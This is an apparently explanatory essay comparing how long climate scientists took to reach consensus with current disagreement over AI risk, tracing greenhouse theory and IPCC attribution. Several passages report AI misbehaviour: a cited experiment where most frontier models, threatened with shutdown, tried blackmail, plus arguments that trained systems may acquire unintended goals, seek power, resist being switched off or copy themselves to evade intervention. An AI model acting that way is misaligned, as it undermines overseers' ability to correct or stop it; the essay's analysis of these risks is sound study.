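# Climate-change consensus as a precedent for AI safety: how long agreement took and what it implies

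## The comparison and what "consensus" means

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often point to climate change as a precedent. They argue that climate scientists took decades to agree that human emissions were warming the planet, that governments took longer still to act, and that AI may not allow the same delay. In a common version of the argument, the scientists took about forty years to agree.

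How useful the climate precedent is depends on what climate scientists agreed on and when one starts and stops counting the years it took. It also depends on whether the delay in question is slow agreement among scientists or slow action by governments. Prominent people who make the comparison tend to be complaining about governments.

### Who makes the comparison

In October 2023, as the British government prepared an AI safety summit, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI unit DeepMind, told The Guardian that the world had to take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). "It took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response" to warming, he said, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". Hassabis wanted governments to begin with something like the Intergovernmental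 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body, founded in 1988, that assesses climate research. He hoped this would be followed by an international AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre, and perhaps one day by an auditor like the UN's nuclear inspectorate. He added that none of these models applied directly to AI.

Hassabis did not consider himself a pessimist, according to *Hope or horror?* (Milmo, 2023), although that May he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By February 2025 he sounded gloomier about governments. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the Paris AI summit's communiqué, and he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI would have to be international and that the world seemed to find this very difficult. "Just look at climate," he said, now citing as evidence of declining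 cooperation between countries what he had cited in 2023 as a mistake to avoid repeating.

Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, writes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (June 2026) that the world has spent forty years building a response to climate change. He lists the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments, hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, and climate disclosures that are now mandatory for listed companies in Australia. He thinks this response falls short but considers it enormous compared with what exists for AI, where he counts a few underfunded national safety institutes, some voluntary commitments, and a community of researchers small enough to fit in one conference hall.

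Chatonsky explains the difference partly by what he calls legibility. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores let people see climate change and measure it, and nothing comparable exists for an AI system whose goals have come apart from its makers' intentions. He wants an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence, sponsored by the UN and insulated from the AI companies, that might report every six months. (The IPCC's major reports come out every five to seven years.)

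Neither man claims that scientists took forty years to agree. The lesson for AI depends on what delayed climate policy. If disagreement among scientists held it up, faster research on AI would help a lot, and early agreement might be most of what the world needs. If governments delayed acting after scientists had agreed, agreement about AI would help much less than its advocates hope. Forty years before Chatonsky's essay was 1986, two years before governments founded the IPCC and nine years before the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate. So people began building at least some of what he admires while scientists were still arguing about the cause.

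Others made the comparison before Hassabis and drew a different lesson. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from earlier in 2023, presents climate as a qualified success, in which decades of patient organising eventually produced cheap solar power and serious legislation. It recommends a long-term strategy for AI too. That only works if there is enough time, and the essay concedes that AI will probably move faster than the climate has, possibly much faster.

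### What the words mean

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from advanced AI. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a system to help design a pathogen, from malfunction, or from loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot correct them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as newer ones are built. In 2023 Hassabis told The Guardian that existing systems were not a risk, but that the next few generations might be once they could plan and remember. Less than three years later, Chatonsky described systems that book flights, send emails and run experiments.

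People who compare "AI risk" with climate change do not always mean the same risk. Hassabis was talking about bioweapons as well as loss of control, while Chatonsky is concerned almost entirely with loss of control. The essay *To Address AI Risks* defends treating all the harms together because growing capabilities drive all of them, much as greenhouse gases drive heat waves, drought and sea-level rise. That may be good advice for building a political movement, but it is a less reliable guide to scientific agreement, because a researcher can be convinced that AI will help hackers and still doubt that any system will ever escape human control.

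Scientific consensus is broad, but not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the relevant experts on a stated proposition, reached through evidence and criticism. It requires identifying those experts, which is easier for the warming of the atmosphere than for the future of AI, which involves computer science, security, economics and politics. The agreement must also come from testing and argument, so a letter with a thousand signatures is limited as evidence of consensus because it records what the signatories think but not how they reached that view.

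The IPCC's consensus is slightly different. Geden (2025) describes a core function of the panel as producing a consensus that is both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. The timing of an IPCC statement therefore depends partly on negotiation, and the statement can lag behind what most researchers already believe.

### Agreement on what?

"Scientists agree about climate change" and "scientists disagree about AI" can each mean at least four things. The table lists four meanings of each.

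| Question | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | The planet is warming | Capabilities will grow |
| What lies behind the danger? | Humans cause the warming | AI systems can misbehave |
| How bad is it? | The warming is dangerous | Catastrophe is likely enough to matter |
| What follows? | What the world should do about it | What the world should do about it |

The rows match only roughly. Scientists can measure warming with instruments, whereas the growth of AI capabilities, as stated, is a forecast. *To Address AI Risks* lists measurement among the ways in which AI is the harder problem, since people can objectively measure global warming but not AI capabilities, still less AI risks. This seems about right for risks but too strong for capabilities, which researchers do measure with large batteries of tests, although they have no single scale comparable to temperature.

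The claim that AI systems can misbehave is probably the easiest of the AI claims to establish, because one well-documented case is enough. Chatonsky cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic placed sixteen frontier models in a simulated company, gave them access to its emails, and threatened them with shutdown. By his account, a majority tried to blackmail the executive making the decision. A sceptic can accept this result and still say that the simulation reveals little about how often models would behave this way outside it, or how much damage they would do. The matching climate claim, that humans caused the warming, was harder to establish because scientists had to rule out the sun, volcanoes and the climate's own natural swings.

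Most of the open disagreement about AI is over how likely catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer modern AI, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI kills everyone, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, also famous in the field, hold the opposite view. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this split as a sign of an immature technical field. That is plausible, but it doesn't show which side is right. Even Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023), who warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, noted in the same abstract a lack of consensus about how exactly such risks arise.

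"Likely enough to matter" also combines an estimate of probability with a judgement about how much probability is too much. Two people can agree on a one per cent chance of disaster and disagree about whether to worry. People can also reject an estimate and still accept that the risk is likely enough to matter. Bhattacharya and Bera, in the climate newsletter *Our house is on fire*, call the mathematical basis of the circulating odds of an AI catastrophe (10 to 25 per cent) unscientific, but then say that odds so high deserve to be taken seriously.

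Evidence alone could not settle what to do in either field, because the answer depends on costs and on what people value. Climate campaigners who agree on all the physics still argue about nuclear power. *To Address AI Risks* recounts that people criticized a 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development as too weak, too strong, too early and too late.

Many comparisons go wrong by matching different kinds of claim. For example, Chico Harlan's article on the two threats, which ran in English as The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), sets the settled science linking fossil fuels to rising temperatures against the mostly speculative risk that AI ends humanity. Both descriptions are fair, but one is about cause and the other is about catastrophe. A closer match for AI extinction would be the chance that warming brings down civilisation, and climate scientists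 have no agreed number for that either. Two experts in Harlan's article also address different questions, so both can be right. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies existential risk, says that AI is the bigger threat to humanity's survival. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental politics, answers that climate change is already killing people.

The same mistake affects a counterexample to the idea that agreement takes decades. The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* points out that physicists concluded within months of the discovery of nuclear fission that it could be used to build a bomb, whereas a decade of vigorous debate has produced no such consensus on the dangers of AI. The physicists agreed that a bomb was possible, but they had not agreed that nuclear war was likely or on what to do about it. The fair comparison is with the claim that AI systems can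 misbehave, and on that claim AI looks much less like an outlier. Still, the fission case shows that scientists can agree quickly when the proposition is narrow and the experiments are easy to repeat.

### Where "forty years" comes from

Estimates of how long climate scientists took to reach consensus differ by a factor of five, depending on which of several defensible start and end dates are used.

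| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1979: the Charney report, a US National Academy of Sciences review of carbon dioxide and climate | 1995: the IPCC finds a discernible human influence on climate | 16 |
| 1957: Roger Revelle and Hans Suess publish on how far the oceans absorb carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | 1995: the same IPCC finding | 38 |
| 1965: science advisers warn the US president about carbon dioxide | 2004: Naomi Oreskes publishes a count of climate papers | 39 |
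| 1979: the Charney report | 2021: the IPCC calls human influence on warming unequivocal | 42 |
| 1896: Svante Arrhenius estimates the warming from added carbon dioxide | 1979: the Charney report | 83 |

Three of the five spans are close to forty years, which probably helps explain why that figure sounds right to people, but they run between different events. One ends in 1995 with a cautious official judgement, another in 2004 with a count of published papers, and the third in 2021, when the IPCC dropped its remaining hedges about whether humans had warmed the planet. A writer can also choose the starting date to get a short delay (1979) or a long one (1896). *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) starts in 1896 and puts consensus about eighty years later.

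The Charney report's panel agreed in 1979 on roughly how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. That year is a reasonable end date for the span measuring agreement that the theory was sound. It also starts two other spans, because most of the work on whether the warming had shown up in the temperature record and whether humans were causing it was still to come. *Joined-up Thinking*, an undated HuffPost contributor post, says most environmental scientists have agreed since about 2000 that slow action risks a global catastrophe, which would put agreement on the danger 43 years after Revelle and Suess.

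Choosing a starting date is also difficult for AI. Chatonsky traces the idea that AI might improve itself in a runaway loop to Vernor Vinge, who wrote about it in 1993. Counting from that year, sixteen years ended in 2009 and forty years will end in 2033. Counting from the extinction statement of May 2023, the dates are 2039 and 2063. The climate precedent therefore gives dates more than half a century apart, and none of them is a forecast of when AI researchers will agree.

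The date of agreement also depends on the kind of evidence. Physical theory was broadly accepted by 1979, when the temperature record could not yet show what was causing the warming. Counts of papers measure what researchers publish, surveys measure what they say when asked, and formal assessments record what a panel will endorse. Each gives climate science its own date of agreement. So there is no single answer to whether AI is now where climate science was in 1979 or in 1995. Researchers could be far along on the evidence that AI systems misbehave and have barely started on the evidence for how likely a catastrophe is.

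## Theory: what could be predicted before it was seen

Climate scientists calculated the warming from carbon dioxide long before they could detect it in the temperature record. The central quantity is climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Most estimates made from 1896 to 1979 fell between 2 and 6 °C. That range is wide, but when two estimates differed, someone could usually find the step where one had gone wrong, though sometimes only decades later. Theorists of AI risk have much less to check each other's work against.

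### Arrhenius and the saturated atmosphere

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, tried to explain the ice ages by changes in carbon dioxide, then known as carbonic acid. Arrhenius began by treating the air as a single layer that absorbs a fraction β of the heat rising from the ground. He assumed that the air and the ground each lose as much heat as they gain. This gave him two equations, which for bare land combine into

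T⁴ = K / (2 − β)

where T is the temperature of the ground measured from absolute zero and K depends on sunshine and on the heat that winds and currents bring in. Suppose the ground is at freezing point and the air absorbs 70 per cent of its heat. If the air absorbs 80 per cent instead, the ground warms by about 5.6 °C.

He then estimated how β changes with carbon dioxide and repeated the calculation for every ten degrees of latitude and each season. In his results, doubling the gas caused about 5 °C of warming near the equator and 6 °C in the far north. He noticed that multiplying carbon dioxide by a given factor adds roughly the same number of degrees each time, a rule that climate scientists still use. He had to assume that cloud cover and the heat carried by winds and ocean currents stayed fixed.

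A simple experiment in 1900 nearly discredited the idea. Another Swedish scientist, Knut Ångström, had an assistant send infrared radiation, the invisible heat that warm bodies give off, through a tube of carbon dioxide. The tube held somewhat less of the gas than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, the rest absorbed almost as much radiation as before. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere already seemed to be absorbing all the radiation it could, so adding more would make hardly any difference. Water vapour also appeared to block the same parts of the spectrum.

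*A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) explains that the mistake was to think of the atmosphere as one sheet of glass. Heat actually moves up through the atmosphere layer by layer. Each layer absorbs some of the heat and radiates some of it onward, until the heat reaches air so thin that radiation can escape to space. Adding carbon dioxide makes that thin air absorb more, so the heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then takes in more energy than it gives off, and warms until the high layers are hot enough to restore the balance. This would happen even if the air near the ground were completely saturated.

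The air isn't saturated anyway. At low pressure, the broad absorption bands seen by Ångström's contemporaries split into narrow lines with gaps between them, and the upper air contains very little water vapour to fill them. Ångström's assistant had also measured badly. He reported a change in absorption of at most 0.4 per cent, where a modern calculation gives about 1 per cent, according to the American Institute of Physics history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). Ångström would probably have dismissed 1 per cent too, although a change of that size in the planet's heat balance matters a good deal.

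Arrhenius made several of these points in a long reply, which other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood. The American physicist E. O. Hulburt supported him in 1931 with a calculation that gave about 4 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but he published it in a journal that few meteorologists read. As late as 1951, the American Meteorological Society's standard reference work described the carbon dioxide theory as abandoned, on the grounds that water vapour already absorbed the relevant radiation.

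### Repairing the calculation

Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who did meteorology in his spare time, revived the theory in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938). He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year, and he expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause about 2 °C of warming.

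Callendar understood that with extra carbon dioxide, the crucial absorption happens higher in the atmosphere. But Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, consider his method a step backward from Arrhenius in some respects. He held the air temperature fixed and calculated only how much more heat would reach the ground. He also left out the water vapour feedback, which Arrhenius had included. In this feedback, warmer air holds more moisture, which traps heat and warms the air further.

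By the 1950s physicists had much better infrared data, largely because the American military had paid for research on the upper atmosphere. In 1956 Gilbert Plass, who calculated radiation for weapons engineers, used a digital computer to work through the spectrum point by point and the atmosphere layer by layer. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 to 4 °C of warming. Plass conceded, in a passage quoted by the website Skeptical Science, that the atmosphere is opaque at the centre of the main carbon dioxide band, but he replied that the saturation argument ignored hundreds of absorption lines outside this opaque region. This answered the old spectroscopic objection, but his warming estimate was no more secure than Callendar's because he too ignored changes in water vapour and clouds. According to AIP, Plass also wrote that if temperatures were still rising at the end of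 the century, this would firmly establish carbon dioxide as a cause of climate change.

The predicted warming depended on the extra carbon dioxide staying in the air, but most scientists assumed the oceans would absorb it. In 1957, Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, working at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, used radioactive carbon as a tracer and found that surface waters absorb a typical molecule of carbon dioxide within about a decade. But Revelle realised that dissolved carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which drives much of the gas back into the air. The surface layer could take up barely a tenth of what a simple calculation suggested. The paper explained this so obscurely that few readers understood it until two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959.

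The temperature calculation came into doubt again in 1963, when Fritz Möller added the water vapour feedback to the kind of calculation Callendar and Plass had done. Small changes in his assumptions changed the answer greatly. Mitchell, in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, quotes Möller's conclusion that the carbon dioxide theory "becomes very questionable". That conclusion was reasonable given his method.

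The mistake was to balance the heat at the ground. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) explains that the ground and the lower atmosphere exchange heat so readily that neither can warm much without the other. The balance that matters is at the top of the atmosphere, between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends to space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, of the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, built a model of a single column of air on this basis. Whenever the temperature dropped by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the model moved heat upward, as rising air does. They added detailed radiation data and assumed that relative humidity stays constant, so that warmer air contains more water vapour. Earlier researchers had used each of these elements, but nobody had combined them all.

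Manabe and Wetherald (1967), in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity*, found that assuming constant relative humidity made surface temperature almost twice as sensitive as assuming a fixed amount of vapour. Their model warmed by 2.36 °C when carbon dioxide doubled and cooled by 2.28 °C when it halved, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021). The model also predicted that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere. A brighter sun would have warmed both, so later researchers could use this difference to tell the two causes apart.

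The 1967 figure is fairly close to today's central estimate of 3 °C, partly by luck. The calculation left out the extra warming from cloud changes and melting snow and ice, and Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that errors in its treatment of radiation happened to offset the omission. So an early number close to the modern one is weaker evidence for a theory than it looks. Stronger evidence is that later scientists could identify the errors and say whether each one raised or lowered the result.

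### How the Charney group got its range

In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to check the theory for the White House science office. Bolin was one of them, and the meteorologist Jule Charney chaired the group. The core of what Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, did fits on one line:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

The warming from doubled carbon dioxide is ΔT = ΔQ/λ, where ΔQ is the extra heating, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is how much more heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms. If nothing changes except temperature, λ is also about 4, and the warming is 1 °C. Water vapour traps some of the heat that would otherwise escape, which cuts λ to about 2 and gives 2 °C. As snow and ice retreat, the planet reflects less sunlight, which lowers λ to around 1.7 and raises the warming to about 2.4 °C.

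Charney's group relied mainly on more elaborate three-dimensional models. Manabe's team at Princeton and James Hansen's at NASA had built theirs independently, and together they supplied five sets of results, only one of them published. The group thought that Manabe's models probably understated some feedbacks and that Hansen's overstated them, so it took 2 °C from Manabe's as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from Hansen's as an upper bound. It then subtracted only half a degree from the lower bound, because it had searched for an effect that would cancel the warming and found none. It added a full degree to the upper bound because high clouds were so poorly understood. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C.

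Charney and colleagues called these bounds "at best informed guesses". They involved much judgement, so climate theory did not reach agreement by deduction alone. But the judgement came at the end of a calculation that others could check piece by piece. For example, another group's interim report that year had put the extra heating at 6 to 8 watts per square metre. Charney's group said this was 1.5 to 2 times too large, and that calculating the term correctly required careful methods that physicists had spent two decades developing.

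Forty-two years later, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. With much better data and computers, the range had halved in width since 1979, but the best estimate had not changed. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Charney's group set its margins by judgement, while the IPCC could draw on decades of observations and evidence from ancient climates.

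For other concentrations of carbon dioxide there is a convenient formula. The heating effect grows roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, at about 4 watts per square metre for each doubling. Romps, Seeley and Edman treat this as a basic fact of climate science, though they note that researchers have offered competing explanations for it. It follows that

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where S is climate sensitivity, C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the new one. Before industry the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it has since passed 420. The ratio is 1.5, and log₂(1.5) is about 0.585. With S at 3 °C, the eventual warming is about 1.75 °C. Charney's limits give 0.9 and 2.6 °C, and the IPCC's likely range gives 1.5 to 2.3 °C.

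The formula gives the eventual warming, and only from carbon dioxide. The oceans take a long time to warm, and Charney's group thought this might delay the warming by several decades, so that a clear warning would come only once much further change was unavoidable.

### What AI theory says

The main theoretical argument that people could lose control of AI systems starts with how developers train them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a system might end up with unintended goals. The reward signal used in training usually captures only part of what the developers want, so a system can learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. The training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in a new setting.

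Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it will probably do better if it keeps running and has money, computers and influence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it under the name "instrumental convergence". Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it has been switched off. Bengio and colleagues describe how a capable system might pursue these advantages by winning people's trust, forming coalitions or copying itself to other servers to avoid human intervention. They add that it may not need to plot, since companies and governments under competitive pressure could hand it influence voluntarily.

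Alex Turner and colleagues expressed part of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, an agent can either accept being switched off or stay on and then choose among three rooms. If we know nothing about its goals and treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it will avoid being switched off is three in four. With ninety-nine rooms, the chance is ninety-nine in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open.

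The proof is sound, but its assumptions may not hold for real systems. It assumes an agent that chooses perfectly, which trained systems don't do. More importantly, it counts possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. The theorem doesn't show which goals training produces. If training reliably produces systems that don't resist being switched off, it doesn't matter that most possible goals would lead a system to resist. Training could also favour ambitious, long-range goals, since those help with difficult tasks, and the theorem would then understate the danger.

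Philosophers have since tested the wider claim. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and prefer choices that leave more options open later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that this supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks the claim contains some truth but may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He finds the claim more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power, which are also the systems that researchers are least able to test safely.

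Unlike Charney's theory, AI theory has no quantity like λ for researchers to argue over. When two climate groups disagreed about warming, they could compare their values for the heating and for each feedback, then go back to the laboratory data. Two AI researchers could agree on every line of Turner's proof, yet one could put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, because they disagree about what goals training produces and the theory has no accepted value for that.

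### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are one part of AI theory that does produce numbers rival groups can recompute. They relate a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as computing power increased over a very wide range. On their figures, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by roughly 11 per cent.

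In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind checked the earlier results and found an important mistake. They concluded that developers following those results were building models that were too large and training them on too little text. They trained a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's previous one on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computing, and it performed better. The correction resembles the one made to greenhouse theory between Callendar and Manabe, but took only two years.

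Scaling laws let a developer forecast fairly well how accurately its next model will predict text, but the developer may still not know whether that model will help someone break into a power station or resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues observe that unforeseen abilities appear as developers scale up their systems, and that people often discover them only after release. Scaling laws are closer to a forecast of carbon dioxide than to a forecast of warming, and AI researchers have no equivalent of climate sensitivity to convert a forecast of accuracy into a forecast of harm. Many of them doubt that a single number could do this, and I think they are probably right, given how many different behaviours count as harm.

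### Greenhouse theory was speculative too

People who take the AI arguments seriously can point out that greenhouse theory also looked speculative for a long time. According to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), scientists learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after Arrhenius. The experts who in 1951 considered the matter closed were wrong, and Arrhenius had identified the flaw in their main objection decades earlier. So we have little reason to ignore a theory just because many experts call it speculative.

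Expert dismissal of a theory as speculative isn't much of a reason to believe it either, since plenty of ideas dismissed that way turn out to be false. AIP also judges that the scientists who dismissed Callendar reasoned well enough, given how little anyone knew about radiation and climate. Better measurements of the things critics had raised, such as the absorption lines and the sea's uptake of carbon, rescued the greenhouse theory. The corresponding work for AI would be to measure what goals, if any, training puts into a system and how stable they are. That could go much faster than climate science did between 1900 and 1956, when hardly anyone was working on the problem. Weart and Pierrehumbert think scientists could have understood the answer to the saturation argument in the 1920s if anybody had thought it important enough.

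The early climate theorists also predicted the amount of warming much better than its timing. Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was about twice today's best estimate, which was respectable for the time. But he expected the doubling to take around three thousand years at the rate people were then burning coal. Callendar and Revelle also made calculations that assumed constant emissions, but emissions kept growing. When a danger depends on how quickly people build something, a theory can be roughly right about the effect and still be wrong about the date by thousands of years.

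## Observation: detecting a change and finding its cause

By 1979 climate scientists had worked out roughly how much warming to expect, but they still had to show that it had begun and that people were causing it. Detection means showing that a change exceeds natural or expected variation, and attribution means showing what caused it. The IPCC took 31 years to go from calling the warming possibly natural to calling human influence unequivocal, and it was sure about the warming well before it was sure about the cause. AI researchers have detected a lot of alarming behaviour in about two years but have not agreed on what causes it.

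### Signal and noise

The rise in carbon dioxide itself was easy to detect. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, Roger Revelle and Charles David Keeling set up monitoring stations in Hawaii and Antarctica. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of its 2021 report, gives concentrations of 315 parts per million in 1958 and 414 in 2020. Carbon dioxide mixes well through the air, and its seasonal rise and fall is regular enough to subtract, so Keeling could see the increase within a few years. Finding the cause was largely a matter of comparing the increase with human emissions. Only about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air, according to the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990, so human emissions were more than enough to explain the rise.

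Temperature is much noisier. Suppose the world warms by 0.02 °C a year, while individual years typically land 0.15 °C above or below the trend. A cautious scientist might wait until the warming reaches twice that variation:

0.02 × t = 2 × 0.15, so t = 15 years

At 0.02 °C a year, the world warms by 0.1 °C in five years, which a single cool year can hide. In fifteen years it warms by 0.3 °C, which chance would rarely produce. How long detection takes therefore depends heavily on the rate of warming. At the 0.003 °C a year that Callendar calculated in 1938, warming of 0.3 °C would take a century. In 1990 the IPCC predicted that it would take ten years if emissions continued unchecked.

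This calculation assumes that all the variation is from one year to the next. But the oceans can warm or cool the surface for decades at a time. If slow swings like these double the variation to 0.30 °C, the wait doubles to thirty years. In the late 1980s nobody knew how big the slow swings were, and the thermometer record was too short to show it.

In June 1988 James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose model the Charney group had used, told a US Senate committee that the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980. He put the probability of such a large warming happening by chance at about 1 per cent, so he was 99 per cent confident that the warming was real. That figure applied only to detection. He also claimed "a high degree of confidence" in attributing the warming to the greenhouse effect, but gave no number.

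Many of Hansen's colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. He had estimated natural variation from only thirty years of data, which can't reveal much about swings that last for decades. Two years later the IPCC found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C in a century, and judged this to be about as large as natural variability. That meant the warming could be mostly natural, or natural cooling could be hiding an even larger human effect. The IPCC did not expect unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect for "a decade or more".

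Hansen turned out to be right, but the IPCC's caution was reasonable given the evidence it had. Hansen was also more worried about missing a real warning, while the IPCC was more worried about raising a false alarm. The 2021 chapter acknowledges that researchers may choose methods based on which error they most want to avoid, and that this choice can reflect their values as well as their data.

### Fingerprints

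Klaus Hasselmann, a German physicist who later shared a Nobel prize with Manabe, had proposed a better method in 1979. He would compare the pattern of change across places and heights with the pattern each possible cause would leave, rather than look only at the global average. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 model had already suggested that added carbon dioxide would leave one such pattern by cooling the upper atmosphere, which a brighter sun would not do.

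Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose that for each degree by which greenhouse gases warm the surface, they cool the upper air by two degrees, and that for each degree by which the sun warms the surface, it warms the upper air by one degree. Scientists then observe that the surface has warmed by 0.5 °C and the upper air has cooled by 0.7 °C. If g is the surface warming from greenhouse gases and s is the surface warming from the sun, then

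g + s = 0.5
−2g + s = −0.7

The solution is g = 0.4 and s = 0.1, so greenhouse gases caused four-fifths of the surface warming. The surface temperature alone could not have shown this, because any values of g and s that add up to 0.5 would have fitted it.

Real studies compare many locations and several causes. Hasselmann gave the most weight to the parts of the pattern where the climate varies least on its own, because a signal stands out best there. Scientists claim detection when the estimate of g stays above zero after they allow for natural variation. To attribute the change to a cause, they also check that the size of the effect matches the prediction and that other known causes can't explain the change. Scientists take both the fingerprints and much of the estimate of natural variation from climate models, so a bad model can produce a convincing but false match.

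In 1996 Ben Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and his colleagues published a fingerprint study. They compared temperatures at different heights in the atmosphere from 1963 to 1987 with the patterns that models predicted from changes in carbon dioxide, ozone and sulphate particles. The observed and predicted patterns were similar, and they became more similar over the period. Santer's team thought human activity was probably part of the reason, but warned that estimates of natural variability were still very uncertain.

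According to an opinion piece in The Hill, critics faulted the IPCC's 1995 conclusion for relying mainly on surface temperatures, when a human influence should also show up in many other parts of the climate. That criticism was valid, according to the piece, but another, that satellites showed no warming, was based on a faulty analysis. Scientists have since had to adjust the satellite data many times, for example because the satellites' orbits decay. Marked differences remain between groups that analyse the same satellite data, according to the IPCC's 2021 chapter, so even in a mature field people can argue for decades about what an instrument measured.

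### Six reports

The IPCC's main statements about the cause of the warming changed as follows. Several reports used terms that the IPCC had defined numerically.

| Report | Statement about cause | Probability behind the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming could be largely natural | None given |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence" suggests a discernible human influence | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66 to 90 per cent |
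| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | More than 90 per cent |
| 2013 | Humans are "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause since the mid-20th century | At least 95 per cent |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None given, because the IPCC treats it as a fact |

The 1990 report had little observational evidence of a human influence. By 1995 scientists had the first fingerprint studies, and their models included sulphate particles from burning fossil fuels. These particles reflect sunlight and had hidden some of the warming.

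The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains how the case became stronger by 2001. Researchers had estimated natural variability with several different models. Even when they at least doubled these estimates, natural variability was unlikely to account for the human signal. They had also run models with only natural causes, such as the sun and volcanoes. These causes could explain some of the warming in the first half of the twentieth century, but not the warming in the second half. In fingerprint studies, researchers could now look for several causes at once, as in the example above, and still find the greenhouse signal.

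By 2007, scientists had many more simulations that included a fuller set of the possible causes of warming, and they had looked for human influence in more kinds of data. That year the IPCC called the warming itself unequivocal, as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) recounts, but it still qualified its conclusion about the cause.

By 2013 scientists had much better data from the oceans and the ice, the kind of evidence that critics had asked for in the 1990s. They had corrected old sea temperatures for differences in how ships had measured them, such as with buckets or in engine intakes. A new network of floats was measuring the ocean down to 2,000 metres, and the IPCC reported that the ocean had absorbed more than 90 per cent of the extra energy since 1971. Satellite and aircraft measurements showed that the Greenland and Antarctic ice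 sheets were losing mass.

The IPCC's *Human influence on the climate system* (2021) reports that the evidence had strengthened further. Eight more years of warming would have strengthened it even without better methods, because the signal kept growing while natural variation stayed about the same size.

The table may make progress look smoother than it was, because the claims in it differ. The 2013 statement is about the dominant cause, but the 2021 sentence only says that humans have warmed the planet. It is more certain partly because it claims less, and it is closer to the 1995 statement than to the one from 2013. (The 2021 report estimated the human share of the warming separately.)

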